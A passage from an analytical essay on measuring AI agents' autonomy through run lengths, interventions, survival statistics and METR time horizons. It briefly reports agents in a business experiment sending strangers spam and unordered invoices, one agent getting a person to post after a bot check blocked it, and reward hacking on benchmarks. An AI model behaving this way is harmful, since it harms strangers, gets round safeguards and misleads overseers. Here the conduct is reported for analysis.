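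Ben's agent ran 20 times as long as Ana's agents did without a new message, and Anthropic's 99.9th percentile would capture that difference. On OpenAI's measure, Ana's agents ran almost three times as long as Ben's, even though, if they ran continuously, she was sending a new message every couple of minutes.

Calculating daily totals from turn lengths requires the number of turns each person makes and the mean turn length, not the median. Individual turn lengths can't be worked out from a daily total, because the same total could come from a few long turns or many short ones.

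Zed's dashboard comes closest to a fair comparison because it times both products the same way. In June 2026, it recorded a median turn of 63 seconds for Claude and 55 seconds for Codex, with 90th percentiles of 7.3 and 6.6 minutes. Users choose which agent to use and which tasks to give it, so even these small differences may have little to do with the agents.

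## Long-run stories and the runs that go uncounted

Percentiles and daily totals summarise millions of runs, but most people hear about long-running agents through single cases, such as an agent that ran a business for three days or a group of agents that proved a theorem in eleven days. These accounts often describe what the agents did hour by hour, which usage charts don't. But people decided when to start and stop each run and whether to write about it, which affects the run lengths the public hears about.

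### Three days in business, mostly asleep

Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment with seven agents, each running a different model. Each agent had 72 hours, an unlocked Mac mini, $300 in a bank account, an email address and a way to take payments. The prompt was "Make as much money as you can, starting now." Apart from $5 that one agent paid itself, they earned nothing.

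Almost every agent chose to sleep for most of its time. The one running Muse slept for more than 40 hours straight, leaving less than 32 hours for everything else.

The group's totals allow a rough check. The seven agents wrote 7.2 million tokens, which would take 40 hours at 50 tokens per second. They also made 27,053 tool calls, which would add about 125 hours if the calls averaged 16.7 seconds, as they do in GitHub Copilot. The sum, 165 hours, is a third of the 504 hours available to seven agents over three days. Both speeds come from other settings, but the result fits an experiment in which most agents slept most of the time.

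If the Muse run reached the limit, its elapsed time was 72 hours. OpenAI's 30-minute gap rule would reduce that to less than 32 hours if the agent slept in one uninterrupted stretch, but would count all 72 if it woke briefly every 20 minutes.

Sleeping can make sense, since an agent that has emailed possible customers may have little to do until they reply. But 40 hours is more than half the time the agent had, and its instructions were to start now.

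Bottleneck Labs set the 72-hour limit in advance, so it doesn't show how long these agents could keep going. Its staff also cut at least two runs short. They stopped the agent running Qwen when people complained about spam, after it had sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. Staff also stopped the agent running Grok, which had sent unwanted emails to job seekers and invoiced strangers. An agent in this experiment could therefore run longer by sleeping than by acting, because sleeping gave nobody a reason to stop it.

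In an earlier experiment, Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, a single agent had 24 hours to promote an existing iPhone app. Chrome used up the computer's memory, the operating system eventually restarted, and the agent made no progress for three hours, an eighth of the run. The agent made 1,129 tool calls, or 47 an hour over the full day and 54 an hour excluding the three frozen hours.

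That run also shows how people can help an agent without supervising it. The agent asked the founder of a patient support group for permission to promote the app on the group's forum, and he agreed. When a bot check blocked the agent from posting, it asked him to post on its behalf, and he agreed again. A count of interventions by the agent's owners would not include his help.

### Eleven days on Fermat's Last Theorem

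Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Anthropic says the agents worked "largely autonomously" for 11 days. The Lean proof has 13 million lines of code and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

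Anthropic doesn't say how much of the run was active work, but the agents wrote about six billion tokens in about 260 hours, an average of about 6,400 per second. Anthropic puts the number of agents in the dozens. If there were sixty, each would have had to write 107 tokens per second around the clock, which is near the top of the range of 70 to 127 that Wiedmann and colleagues measured for other models. Unless the model was unusually fast or there were many subagents, the team can't have been idle for much of the run.

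At that rate, the Fermat team would have matched the seven business agents' entire output in under 20 minutes. Elapsed time overstates how busy the business agents were and leaves out most of the work in the Fermat run.

The agents could work in parallel because of Prove2Me, a platform from a research group at Columbia University's DAPLab. The platform organises a project as a tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs (DAPLab, 2026). One agent can prove a statement by assuming the statements below it are true, while other agents prove those.

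The agents spent some of their time duplicating work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline with excerpts from Claude's reasoning, shows three agents noticing the same finished theorem within 25 seconds of each other. Near the end, one agent planned to query the platform every ten seconds to see whether the final theorem had gone through. Agents also checked each other's statements before anyone tried to prove them. This caught several false statements, and an hour of checking could save many hours spent trying to prove them.

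People wrote no mathematics during the run, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. They occasionally set priorities or offered encouragement. Tianyi Peng, the Anthropic researcher whose Columbia group built the platform, told the agents that one topic "sounds high priority" and asked them to finish another soon. The project took eleven days, but the longest stretch without a message from a person, which Anthropic doesn't report, could be much shorter.

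Even the start and end of the run are partly a matter of choice. The platform marked the theorem as proved at 10 pm on 17 August, but it had checked each proof separately. The team recompiled everything the next morning and built it as a single project on 19 August. The run lasted 13 days if it is counted until that build.

The start matters more, because the 11 days leave out some of the time that went into the result. Anthropic reports that several earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. It doesn't say how many attempts there were or how long they lasted. Work from them makes up about 7% of the finished proof, not counting boilerplate, or roughly 700,000 lines.

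### A second try at the Riemann hypothesis

Anthropic also describes a Claude project on the Riemann hypothesis, a problem connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt it. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner prompted it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents. The project produced a new lower bound, a more modest result than a proof.

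The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. If 60 subagents had run for the full day and a half, they would have logged 2,160 hours in total and written about four tokens per second each. Models normally write far faster, so most of the subagents must have run only briefly or spent most of their time waiting. Multiplying the number of agents by the elapsed time would greatly overstate how much they wrote.

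| Run | Elapsed time | Agents | Evidence of activity | Human contact | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven businesses | 72 h limit | 7, working separately | 7.2 million tokens; mostly asleep | Staff stopped at least two | No agent made money |
| iPhone app | 24 h | 1 | 1,129 tool calls; frozen for 3 h | A forum founder helped | Five more users, no new revenue |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 11 days | Dozens | 6 billion tokens | Occasional instructions | Several earlier attempts |
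| Riemann hypothesis | 1.5 days for the second try | About 60 subagents | 31 million tokens over both tries | At least two prompts | 650 ideas in the first try |

### The attempts behind an announcement

Companies are more likely to announce a long run if it succeeds. Suppose a company keeps attempting a hard problem and each attempt has a one-in-five chance of working. On average, four attempts fail before one succeeds. If each failure takes three days and the success takes 11, the company spends 23 days on the problem but can announce a run of 11. The announcement would be true, but someone who started a similar run because of it would have a four-in-five chance of failing.

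Failures can attract attention too. Both of Bottleneck Labs' headlines are about spam, dishonesty and lost money, and the company might not have written a blog post about a dull run in which an agent sold two subscriptions. But the larger experiment is easier to learn from than a lone success, because it began with a fixed group of seven and its totals cover all seven.

Another problem with records is that they rise as more people use agents, even if no model improves. Cautious new users can lower a percentile but not a record. Under the power law from the usage data, multiplying the length by about 3.5 cuts the number of turns that exceed it to a tenth. Ten times as many turns would therefore typically make the longest one about 3.5 times as long, and twice as many would make it about 45% longer.

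### Runs whose end nobody saw

Announcements leave out failures, and ordinary statistics can leave out runs that haven't ended. A run is *censored* if its full length is unknown because something cut it off or nobody observed it to the end. A censored run still gives a minimum length. If an agent was still working when the researchers stopped watching after an hour, its run lasted at least an hour.

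Suppose ten runs start together and the researchers watch for 60 minutes. Six finish, after 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 40 minutes, and four are still going. The median of the six finished runs is 17.5 minutes. But the median of all ten is between 30 and 40 minutes, because the fifth-shortest run lasted 30 minutes and the sixth-shortest lasted 40. Dropping the unfinished runs cuts the median roughly in half, because the longest runs are the most likely to be unfinished.

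The usual remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, named after the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier. It estimates S(t), the share of runs that last longer than t:

S(t) = Π (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of runs still under observation just before a finishing time, and dᵢ is the number that finish at that time. Π multiplies the results for every finishing time up to t. For the ten runs:

| Minutes | Running just before | Finish | Share that continue | S(t) |
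|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 80% |
| 15 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 70% |
| 20 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 60% |
| 30 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 50% |
| 40 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 40% |

The estimate reaches 50% at 30 minutes and stays there until 40, which gives the same median as lining up the runs.

Simple counting works here because all four unfinished runs outlasted every finished one. The method is more useful when runs drop out at different times. Suppose two of the four unfinished runs drop out early, at 12 and 25 minutes, because their laptops lose contact with the log server. By 15 minutes, two runs have finished and one has dropped out, so seven are left. When one of the seven finishes, S(t) falls from 80% to 80% × 6/7, or 69%. It falls to 57% at 20 minutes and 43% at 30, so the estimated median is 30 minutes.

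| Treatment of the four censored runs | Median |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 17.5 min |
| Pretend they finished when last seen | 22.5 min |
| Kaplan–Meier | 30 min |

The method gives each lost run credit for the time when someone was watching it, without treating the moment it disappeared as its finish.

The lack of data after the last observation is a serious problem for anyone interested in the longest runs. Four of the original ten runs were still going after an hour, and they could have stopped a minute later or continued for a week. So the 90th percentile is unknown, and the average is at least 36 minutes, compared with 20 for the finished runs alone.

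The method would produce no median for the business experiment if the agents that staff left alone all ran to the 72-hour limit. None of the seven would then have stopped on its own, so S(t) would stay at 100% throughout.

The method works better for timed benchmarks. In Wiedmann and colleagues' experiment, an analyst could record each run that timed out as "longer than 5 minutes", or whichever limit applied, and still estimate how long runs typically take.

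No calculation can recover a run that never entered the data, such as one missing from SWE-chat because the developer discarded the agent's work. Such a run isn't censored, because a censored run appears in the data with a known minimum length, such as an hour.

### When people stop the runs that look stuck

Kaplan–Meier relies on the strong assumption that runs cut off at a given moment would have continued much like the runs still under observation. A time limit set in advance usually satisfies this assumption, because the limit applies whatever the agent is doing. A lost internet connection probably does too. But people often interrupt an agent because of how the run is going, which can violate the assumption.

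Suppose that 50 of 100 runs are healthy and would finish in ten minutes, and the other 50 are stuck and would run for 100 minutes. After five minutes, users notice the stuck runs and stop them. The researcher then has 50 runs censored at five minutes and 50 that finished at ten. The Kaplan–Meier method treats the stuck runs as if they would have behaved like the healthy ones, so it estimates that all 100 would have finished within ten minutes, when half would have taken 100.

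People can also give up on runs that were about to succeed. On the morning of the fifth day of the Fermat project, the agents estimated in their shared plan that the rest of one major theorem would take one to three weeks. They finished it that evening. Later, they expected another step to take weeks, but it took two hours and 16 minutes. A supervisor who believed the first estimate and stopped the project on day five would have recorded a failed run of about four days.

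A researcher who doesn't know why runs were cut short can still calculate how much the reasons could affect the result. The lowest estimate assumes that every censored run would have ended the moment it was cut short, and the highest assumes that every censored run would have outlasted all the completed ones. For the ten runs with two early losses, the median is 22.5 minutes under the first assumption and between 30 and 40 under the second. If the whole range supports the same conclusion, the reasons for the interruptions don't matter much.

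### Counting whatever is running now

Leaving out unfinished runs makes typical run times look too short. Looking only at agents running at a particular moment has the opposite effect.

Suppose that 60 one-minute runs and one 60-minute run start every hour, spread evenly. The average number of runs in progress is the number that start per hour multiplied by their length in hours, which is 60 × 1/60 = 1 for the short runs and 1 × 1 = 1 for the long runs. So at a random moment, half the agents at work are on a long run, even though only one run in 61 is long.

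| | Counting every run that starts | Counting runs in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Share that last an hour | 1.6% | 50% |
| Average length | 2 min | 30.5 min |

Statisticians call this *length-biased sampling*, because a run's chance of being in the sample is proportional to its length. The average length of the runs in progress is E[T²] / E[T], where T is the length of a run and E is the average over all runs. Here that is 60 divided by 1.97, or 30.5 minutes.

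A manager who opens a dashboard of active agents sees a sample of the runs in progress at that moment. This sample is useful for deciding how many servers the agents need, because a long run occupies a server for longer, but it overstates how often a task leads to a long run. To correct for this, an analyst can wait for each sampled run to end and give it a weight of one divided by its length. In a sample of 50 short runs and 50 that are 60 times as long, the long runs would then have a combined weight of 50/60, compared with 50 for the short ones, which restores the true proportion of one long run in every 61.

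Studies that use a fixed period of logs can have either problem. If runs start at a steady rate, this is how a one-day log would represent them, compared with the number that start each day:

| Length of run | Keep only runs that start and end that day | Keep every run active that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99.9% | 100.1% |
| 6 hours | 75% | 125% |
| 30 hours | 0% | 225% |

The first rule misses a six-hour run that starts after 6 pm or began the day before, and it misses every run longer than 24 hours. Even a week of logs is too short to contain the whole Fermat project. The second rule includes runs that began on earlier days, so it overcounts long runs. A fairer approach is to take every run that starts during the day, follow it for as long as possible, and treat it as censored if it's still going when the records end.

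### How turns end

All of these calculations depend on what counts as the end of a run. In its study of Claude Code, Anthropic stops the clock when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. A crash is another possibility. The same 20 minutes means something different in each case:

- If the agent finished, 20 minutes is how long it took to do the job, or at least to decide that it had.
- If it asked a question, 20 minutes is how long it worked before it wanted help.
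- If a person interrupted, the agent would have gone on for more than 20 minutes, though perhaps not usefully.
- If the software crashed, 20 minutes mostly reflects how reliable the computer was.

A crash can easily look like a finished job if the log stops when a laptop fails and the analyst takes the last event as the end of the turn. In other cases, the measured time may keep increasing after the agent stops working, as it did during the three hours when the iPhone app agent was frozen.

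Anthropic had Claude sort the reasons for stopping, using samples of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To see test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was too slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
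| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Several of Claude's reasons for stopping depend on how well the person prepared the job. If the person supplies the passwords, gives the agent a way to run the tests and says which approach to take, some of the most common reasons disappear. The next run may then be much longer even though the model is no better at working alone.

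Interruptions don't all reflect badly on the agent either. Some people stop Claude because it's hanging, but others stop it because they already have what they need, and they may be satisfied. The log shows an interrupted turn in both cases. Both kinds of interruption are also connected with how the run was going, and Kaplan–Meier handles such interruptions badly.

Claude asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which breaks hard jobs into shorter turns. An agent that asks three questions during a two-hour job might produce four half-hour turns, while one that guesses the answers produces a single two-hour turn. The agent that guesses is four times as autonomous when measured by turn length, even though it may have built the wrong thing.

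Interruptions can shorten the longest turns even if they are rare overall. New users interrupt about 5% of turns, and experienced users about 9%. Suppose an interruption is equally likely in every minute of work, and turns average 4.3 minutes, as they do in the TraceLab logs. Then the chance that a 45-minute job finishes without an interruption is e^(−0.09 × 45/4.3), or 39%, at the experienced users' rate, and 59% at the new users' rate. The real effect could be smaller, since people may notice problems early and leave an agent alone once it's going well.

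A single curve of run lengths hides these differences. Suppose three of the six runs that ended in the original ten-run example finished the job, at 10, 20 and 40 minutes. The other three ended when the agent stopped to ask a question at 5 minutes, a person interrupted at 15, and the software crashed at 30. After an hour, 60% of the runs have ended, but only 30% have finished the job.

A developer deciding whether to leave an agent alone for an hour would learn more from the actual outcomes than from an estimate of finishing alone: three runs finished, one needed an answer, one needed stopping, one crashed and four were still going. If questions, interruptions and crashes are treated as censored, Kaplan–Meier estimates that 39% of runs finish within the hour (1 − 8/9 × 6/7 × 4/5). That figure applies only if no agent asks a question, nobody interrupts and nothing crashes, and if the runs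 that ended those ways would otherwise have done as well as the rest. An agent that stops to ask for a password would probably not have finished without it.

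## Measuring by how long a person would need

Slow servers, long test suites and waits for absent developers all lengthen an agent's run without changing what it does. Some researchers therefore rate tasks by *human-equivalent time*, which is how long a skilled person would need, instead of timing the agent. They then rate the agent by the tasks it can finish.

The 60-step job described earlier took anywhere from 10.7 to 44.5 minutes for identical work. If a person would need three hours for it, it counts as a three-hour task regardless of how fast the model writes or how long the developer is away. Only the slow test suite could still affect the measurement, because a person would have to wait for it too.

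The best-known measure of this kind is METR's time horizon, the human time of tasks that an agent has a 50% chance of completing.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts with self-contained tasks that software can score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, used 170 of them to test 12 models from 2019 to 2025. The longest tasks take people roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest. One of the long tasks, according to emptysqua.re's review of the paper, is to speed up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours.

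To time each task, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which is the nth root of the product of n times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long, whereas the ordinary average would be two and a half. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

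An agent then attempts each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs, with a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which the agent passes by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve for probabilities, to the successes and failures. One way to write it is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β · log₂(h/t)))

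Here t is the time a person would need for the task, P(t) is the agent's chance of success and h is the time horizon. The logarithm is the number of doublings between t and h, and β determines how sharply the chance of success falls with each doubling of t. When t equals h, the logarithm is zero and the chance of success is 50%, whatever β is.

With a horizon of 120 minutes and β = 1, the curve gives:

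| Human time for the task | Distance from the horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 3 doublings below | 95% |
| 30 minutes | 2 doublings below | 88% |
| 1 hour | 1 doubling below | 73% |
| 2 hours | | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 doubling above | 27% |
| 8 hours | 2 doublings above | 12% |

The horizon alone doesn't show how reliable the agent is on shorter tasks. On this curve, the success rate is 80% for 46-minute tasks. If β were 0.5, the horizon would still be two hours, but the 80% point would drop to 18 minutes. In a post for METR about such limitations, one of the paper's main authors points out that some jobs are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. The agent in the table reaches that rate only on tasks that take about eight minutes or less.

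A 50% success rate can be an average over tasks that an agent always completes and tasks that it always fails. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning a failed task may therefore be a waste of time, because the agent might never be able to do it.

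### Hours of work and hours of running

According to METR, agents are faster than people largely because they take fewer actions, since they often write code in one go and have less to look up. Many also write code much faster than people do. METR doesn't publish exact run times because they vary greatly with the agent's setup and the company serving the model.

Claude Opus 4.5's horizon is four hours and 49 minutes, while the turn at Claude Code's 99.9th percentile lasts 42 minutes. An agent that works seven times as fast as a person would finish a task that takes a person four hours and 49 minutes in about 41 minutes, so the agent's speed could explain the whole gap.

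OpenAI's September 2026 post on its own research uses hours for both human time and run time, which makes the two easy to confuse. Its "agent-workdays" are run time. It also reports that over half of successful "4-8 hour tasks" involved an intervention, but those hours are OpenAI's estimates of how long a person would need.

Kahn's *Fortune* article, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026), appears to swap the time agents ran and the time a person would need. It describes three days of agents running as three days of "research output", and it applies the finding about interventions to tasks that "took agents between four and eight hours". OpenAI's post doesn't give run times for those tasks.

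The one changed phrase makes a large difference. Suppose a typical task in this group would take a person six hours, and the agent works five times as fast, so it runs for 72 minutes. If half the tasks need at least one intervention, people step in at least once per 2.4 hours of running time, on average. On *Fortune*'s reading, the agent runs for six hours per task, and people might step in only once every 12 hours, which makes the agent look five times as independent.

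Other outlets reported the same finding with varying care. eWeek correctly described the tasks as "estimated to take a human four to eight hours". The newsletter The Rundown AI wrote of tasks "lasting four to eight hours", which could mean the person's time or the agent's. Tunguz, an investor who blogs about technology, used the finding to estimate what agents could achieve in the 16 hours between one working day and the next, and got a yield of about 50%. But a task that would take a person six hours doesn't fill most of an overnight shift if the agent needs only an hour for it. And if the agent has a question after 20 minutes, it may sit idle until morning. The 50% estimate also ignores failures, since OpenAI's figure covers only tasks that succeeded.

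### Faults in the human clock

Human time is also an imperfect measure because it depends on how well the person knows the project. METR's hired professionals have never seen the project they are working on, so METR compares them to a new hire or a freelancer. In a hypothetical case, someone who maintains the code every day might need 30 minutes for a job that takes a newcomer two hours. A model with a two-hour horizon could then do work that takes the maintainer only 30 minutes. METR says this unfamiliarity probably makes its task lengths overstate how long experts would take, which makes horizons look longer.

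Leaving out failed attempts lowers the estimate of a task's length. Suppose three people try a task. Two finish, in two and three hours, and the third gives up after eight. METR's method uses only the two successes and records their geometric mean, 2.4 hours. The third attempt is a censored run, which means it shows only that this person would have needed more than eight hours. Counting it as exactly eight would raise the estimate to 3.6 hours, which is still a minimum.

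METR ignored failed human attempts because people often failed for reasons it considered irrelevant to how long the task takes. This is a fair concern, since someone quitting out of boredom reveals little about the task. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that taking failed attempts into account raises horizons by 28% to 47%. It also tested what would happen if all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another. Horizons then moved by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a two-hour horizon could be 52 minutes or more than four and a half hours.

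The growth rate is much more robust. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. When METR (2026) introduced a new set of tasks in January, it compared the old trend with one that combined new estimates with old ones for the earliest models, and both had a doubling time of 196 days. This makes sense because if every human time is 50% too short, every model's horizon is too short by the same proportion, so the growth rate doesn't change.

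An error that grows with task length would change how fast horizons appear to grow, though. If METR assigned its best people to its hardest tasks, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and newer models' horizons would be too low. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR. The METR post also notes that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a consistent mistake in their estimated lengths could distort the measured growth in horizons in 2025.

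The standard curve also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, refitted the results of 26 models on 228 tasks, and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI models between about two and 30 minutes of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model's horizon could rise quickly from three to 30 minutes without the model having improved very much.

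Horizons also depend heavily on the kind of work, so a figure such as "five hours" is only meaningful if the type of task is given. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When its researchers applied the same method to other kinds of work, horizons in mathematics were fairly similar, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. An agent with a five-hour horizon in software might have a horizon of only three to eight minutes for clicking through a website.

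### Running out of long tasks

The measure is least reliable for the strongest models. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from one hour and 49 minutes to 20 hours and 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the estimate was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR has far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and most of the human times for the long ones are guesses rather than measurements.

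To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks that the agent often fails. Suppose two models have horizons of 24 and 48 hours, with β = 1, and the longest tasks in the set take a person eight hours. The first model would solve 83% of those tasks and the second 93%. With 20 such tasks, the first would solve about 17 and the second about 19, so two lucky runs could double a model's apparent horizon.

When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it was using. Its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting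 by *MIT Technology Review*.

The update also includes more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Longer tasks help METR find the 50% point again, but they would not reveal this gap, because a task that requires judgment can be hard for an agent even if a person needs little time for it.

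Timing people also becomes impractical as tasks get longer. One attempt at a task of 167 working hours takes a person a month, and METR would want several successful attempts at each task. For the longest tasks, researchers will probably have to estimate how long a person would need.

### When a model estimates the time

Companies that study everyday use already rely on estimates, because nobody has timed a person doing the same jobs. In their study of Codex, Johnston and colleagues used automated classifiers, models that label users' requests so that researchers don't have to read them. Among other things, the classifiers estimated how long an experienced human would need for each task.

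From the start of 2026 to June, the share of individual users who had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI estimated that by May, 80.6% of individual users had made a request that would take a person more than half an hour, and 70.2% had made one that would take more than an hour.

These figures describe what people asked for, so a request to build a complete accounting system counts as long even if Codex produces something useless. A tenfold rise is evidence of growing ambition and perhaps of growing trust, but it doesn't show that agents completed ten times as many long tasks.

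An "at least one" share also rises when people simply send more requests. If each request has a probability p of being a long one, the chance that someone who sends n requests sends at least one long one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose one request in 200 is for more than eight hours of work, and that never changes:

| Requests per person | Share of people with at least one long request |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% |
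| 20 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 26.0% |

If people went from sending five requests to sending 60, the share with at least one long request would rise tenfold without any change in the kind of work they delegate. Codex use has been growing quickly, so more requests per person probably explain part of the rise. To explain all of it, requests per person would have to increase twelvefold, which seems a lot for a group that includes many casual users. It would be better to track the share of all requests that are long, or to compare the "at least one" share among people who send similar numbers of requests.

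The same table shows why the classifier's accuracy matters so much. If nobody ever asked for more than eight hours of work, but the classifier mistook one short request in 200 for a long one, the shares would be exactly the same. An error rate of 0.5% would be excellent for most purposes, but here it could make a sizeable group of users look ambitious when they aren't.

Such a classifier is hard to check, because when Codex does a job, nobody knows how long a person would have taken. Johnston and colleagues were able to check a different classifier, which sorts people by the type of work they do, against employees' job titles. It put more than 90% of engineers and more than 90% of sales staff in the expected group. Researchers can test a human-time classifier on tasks that people have timed, such as METR's, but those tasks have clear instructions and a defined goal, while a request such as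 "make the app faster" could mean an afternoon's work or a month's.

Estimates can also go wrong when a request contains many small jobs. METR counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people could work on them side by side. A long task, in its sense, is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals another problem. But if a user asks Codex to fix 40 unrelated bugs that would each take a person half an hour, a classifier that estimates total labour will record a 20-hour task, even though the agent never has to handle more than half an hour's work at once.

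Anthropic relies on similar judgments. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026 weights tasks by how long a person would need and partly depends on Claude's own ratings. This weighting can greatly change Claude's share. If Claude leads one eight-hour task and people lead 16 half-hour tasks, its share is 50% by human time but 6% by number of tasks.

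### Success rates inside OpenAI

OpenAI returned to the subject in November with figures that combine human time with whether anyone had to help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the shares of research tasks that agents completed without human intervention. The last two rows below are rough estimates from fitting METR's kind of curve to each month's two success rates:

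| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Human time at which success would be 50% | about 50 min | about 2.2 h |
| Human time at which success would be 80% | about 13 min | about 16 min |

The fit treats every task as if it were at the geometric midpoint of its range, about 2.8 or 5.7 hours, and the 80% points lie far outside the data. They are useful mainly for showing how much the result depends on the chosen level of reliability. The same four percentages give a 50% point that grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months and an 80% point that hardly moved.

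This helps explain a dispute about METR's measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that METR-style estimates of horizons at 80% success are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data for matching models. Naam concludes that benchmarks badly overstate the length of tasks that agents can manage in real research.

Naam is probably right about the direction. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. OpenAI's researchers also give their agents work that depends on knowledge of the company's systems, and METR deliberately avoids tasks that require this kind of knowledge.

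The factor of 33 is much less certain. The METR side of the comparison was estimated by converting the models' scores on a general index of AI capability, not by testing them on METR's tasks. The two sides also count human hours differently, since METR counts the hours a newcomer would need.

Errors in the estimated human times would also widen the gap. If a classifier sometimes labels a ten-hour task as a 20-minute one, agents will seem to fail at short tasks, and if it makes the reverse mistake, they will seem to succeed at long ones. Success then appears to fall only slowly as tasks get longer, which puts the 80% point far below the 50% point. In the October fit, the 80% point is eight times shorter, compared with 2.6 times in the earlier example with β = 1. Some of the gap that Naam found may therefore come from noisy estimates rather than weak agents.

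The rise from March to October also has more than one possible cause. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which jobs they give to agents. If they learned to keep unsuitable jobs for themselves, agents would succeed more often even without better models. But the figures would understate the models' improvement if researchers began delegating harder jobs of the same length.

Length is also an incomplete measure of difficulty. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. Monitoring is also the hardest kind of work to convert into human time. A person monitoring a three-day training run might check it for five minutes every few hours. That could count as three days of human time or about two hours, depending on whether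 elapsed or active time is used.

Still, OpenAI's figures are closer to what people mean by independence than METR's horizon is. METR's tasks involve no back-and-forth with a person, so the horizon shows what an agent can finish alone but not how much help it would need with the rest. The two OpenAI posts together allow a rough estimate of how often agents succeed when they can get help. If over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still involved an intervention in October, the 35% of tasks that agents completed alone would imply an eventual success rate above 70%. OpenAI changed its method between the posts, so the true figure could be quite different. But agents that fail alone on tasks of that length often seem to succeed with some help. A yes-or-no measure of intervention doesn't show how much help they needed, because it treats one short correction the same as a dozen long ones.

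## Counting decisions and interventions instead of minutes

The job described earlier takes 60 steps no matter how slow the model, the tests or the developer are. Counting steps or tool calls would therefore avoid the most obvious problem with measuring time, which is that delays inflate it. These counts can be taken from the same logs as the times.

### How many steps agents take

The TraceLab logs give these counts for each turn:

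| Per turn | 25th percentile | Median | 90th | 99th | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls | 0 | 2 | 30 | 113 | 10.8 |
| Steps after the first | 0 | 1 | 20 | 86 | 7.8 |

In at least a quarter of turns, the agent answered without using any tools. The 99th percentile is 56 times the median for tool calls and 69 times the median for elapsed time. This similar spread suggests that long turns are long partly because the agent does more in them.

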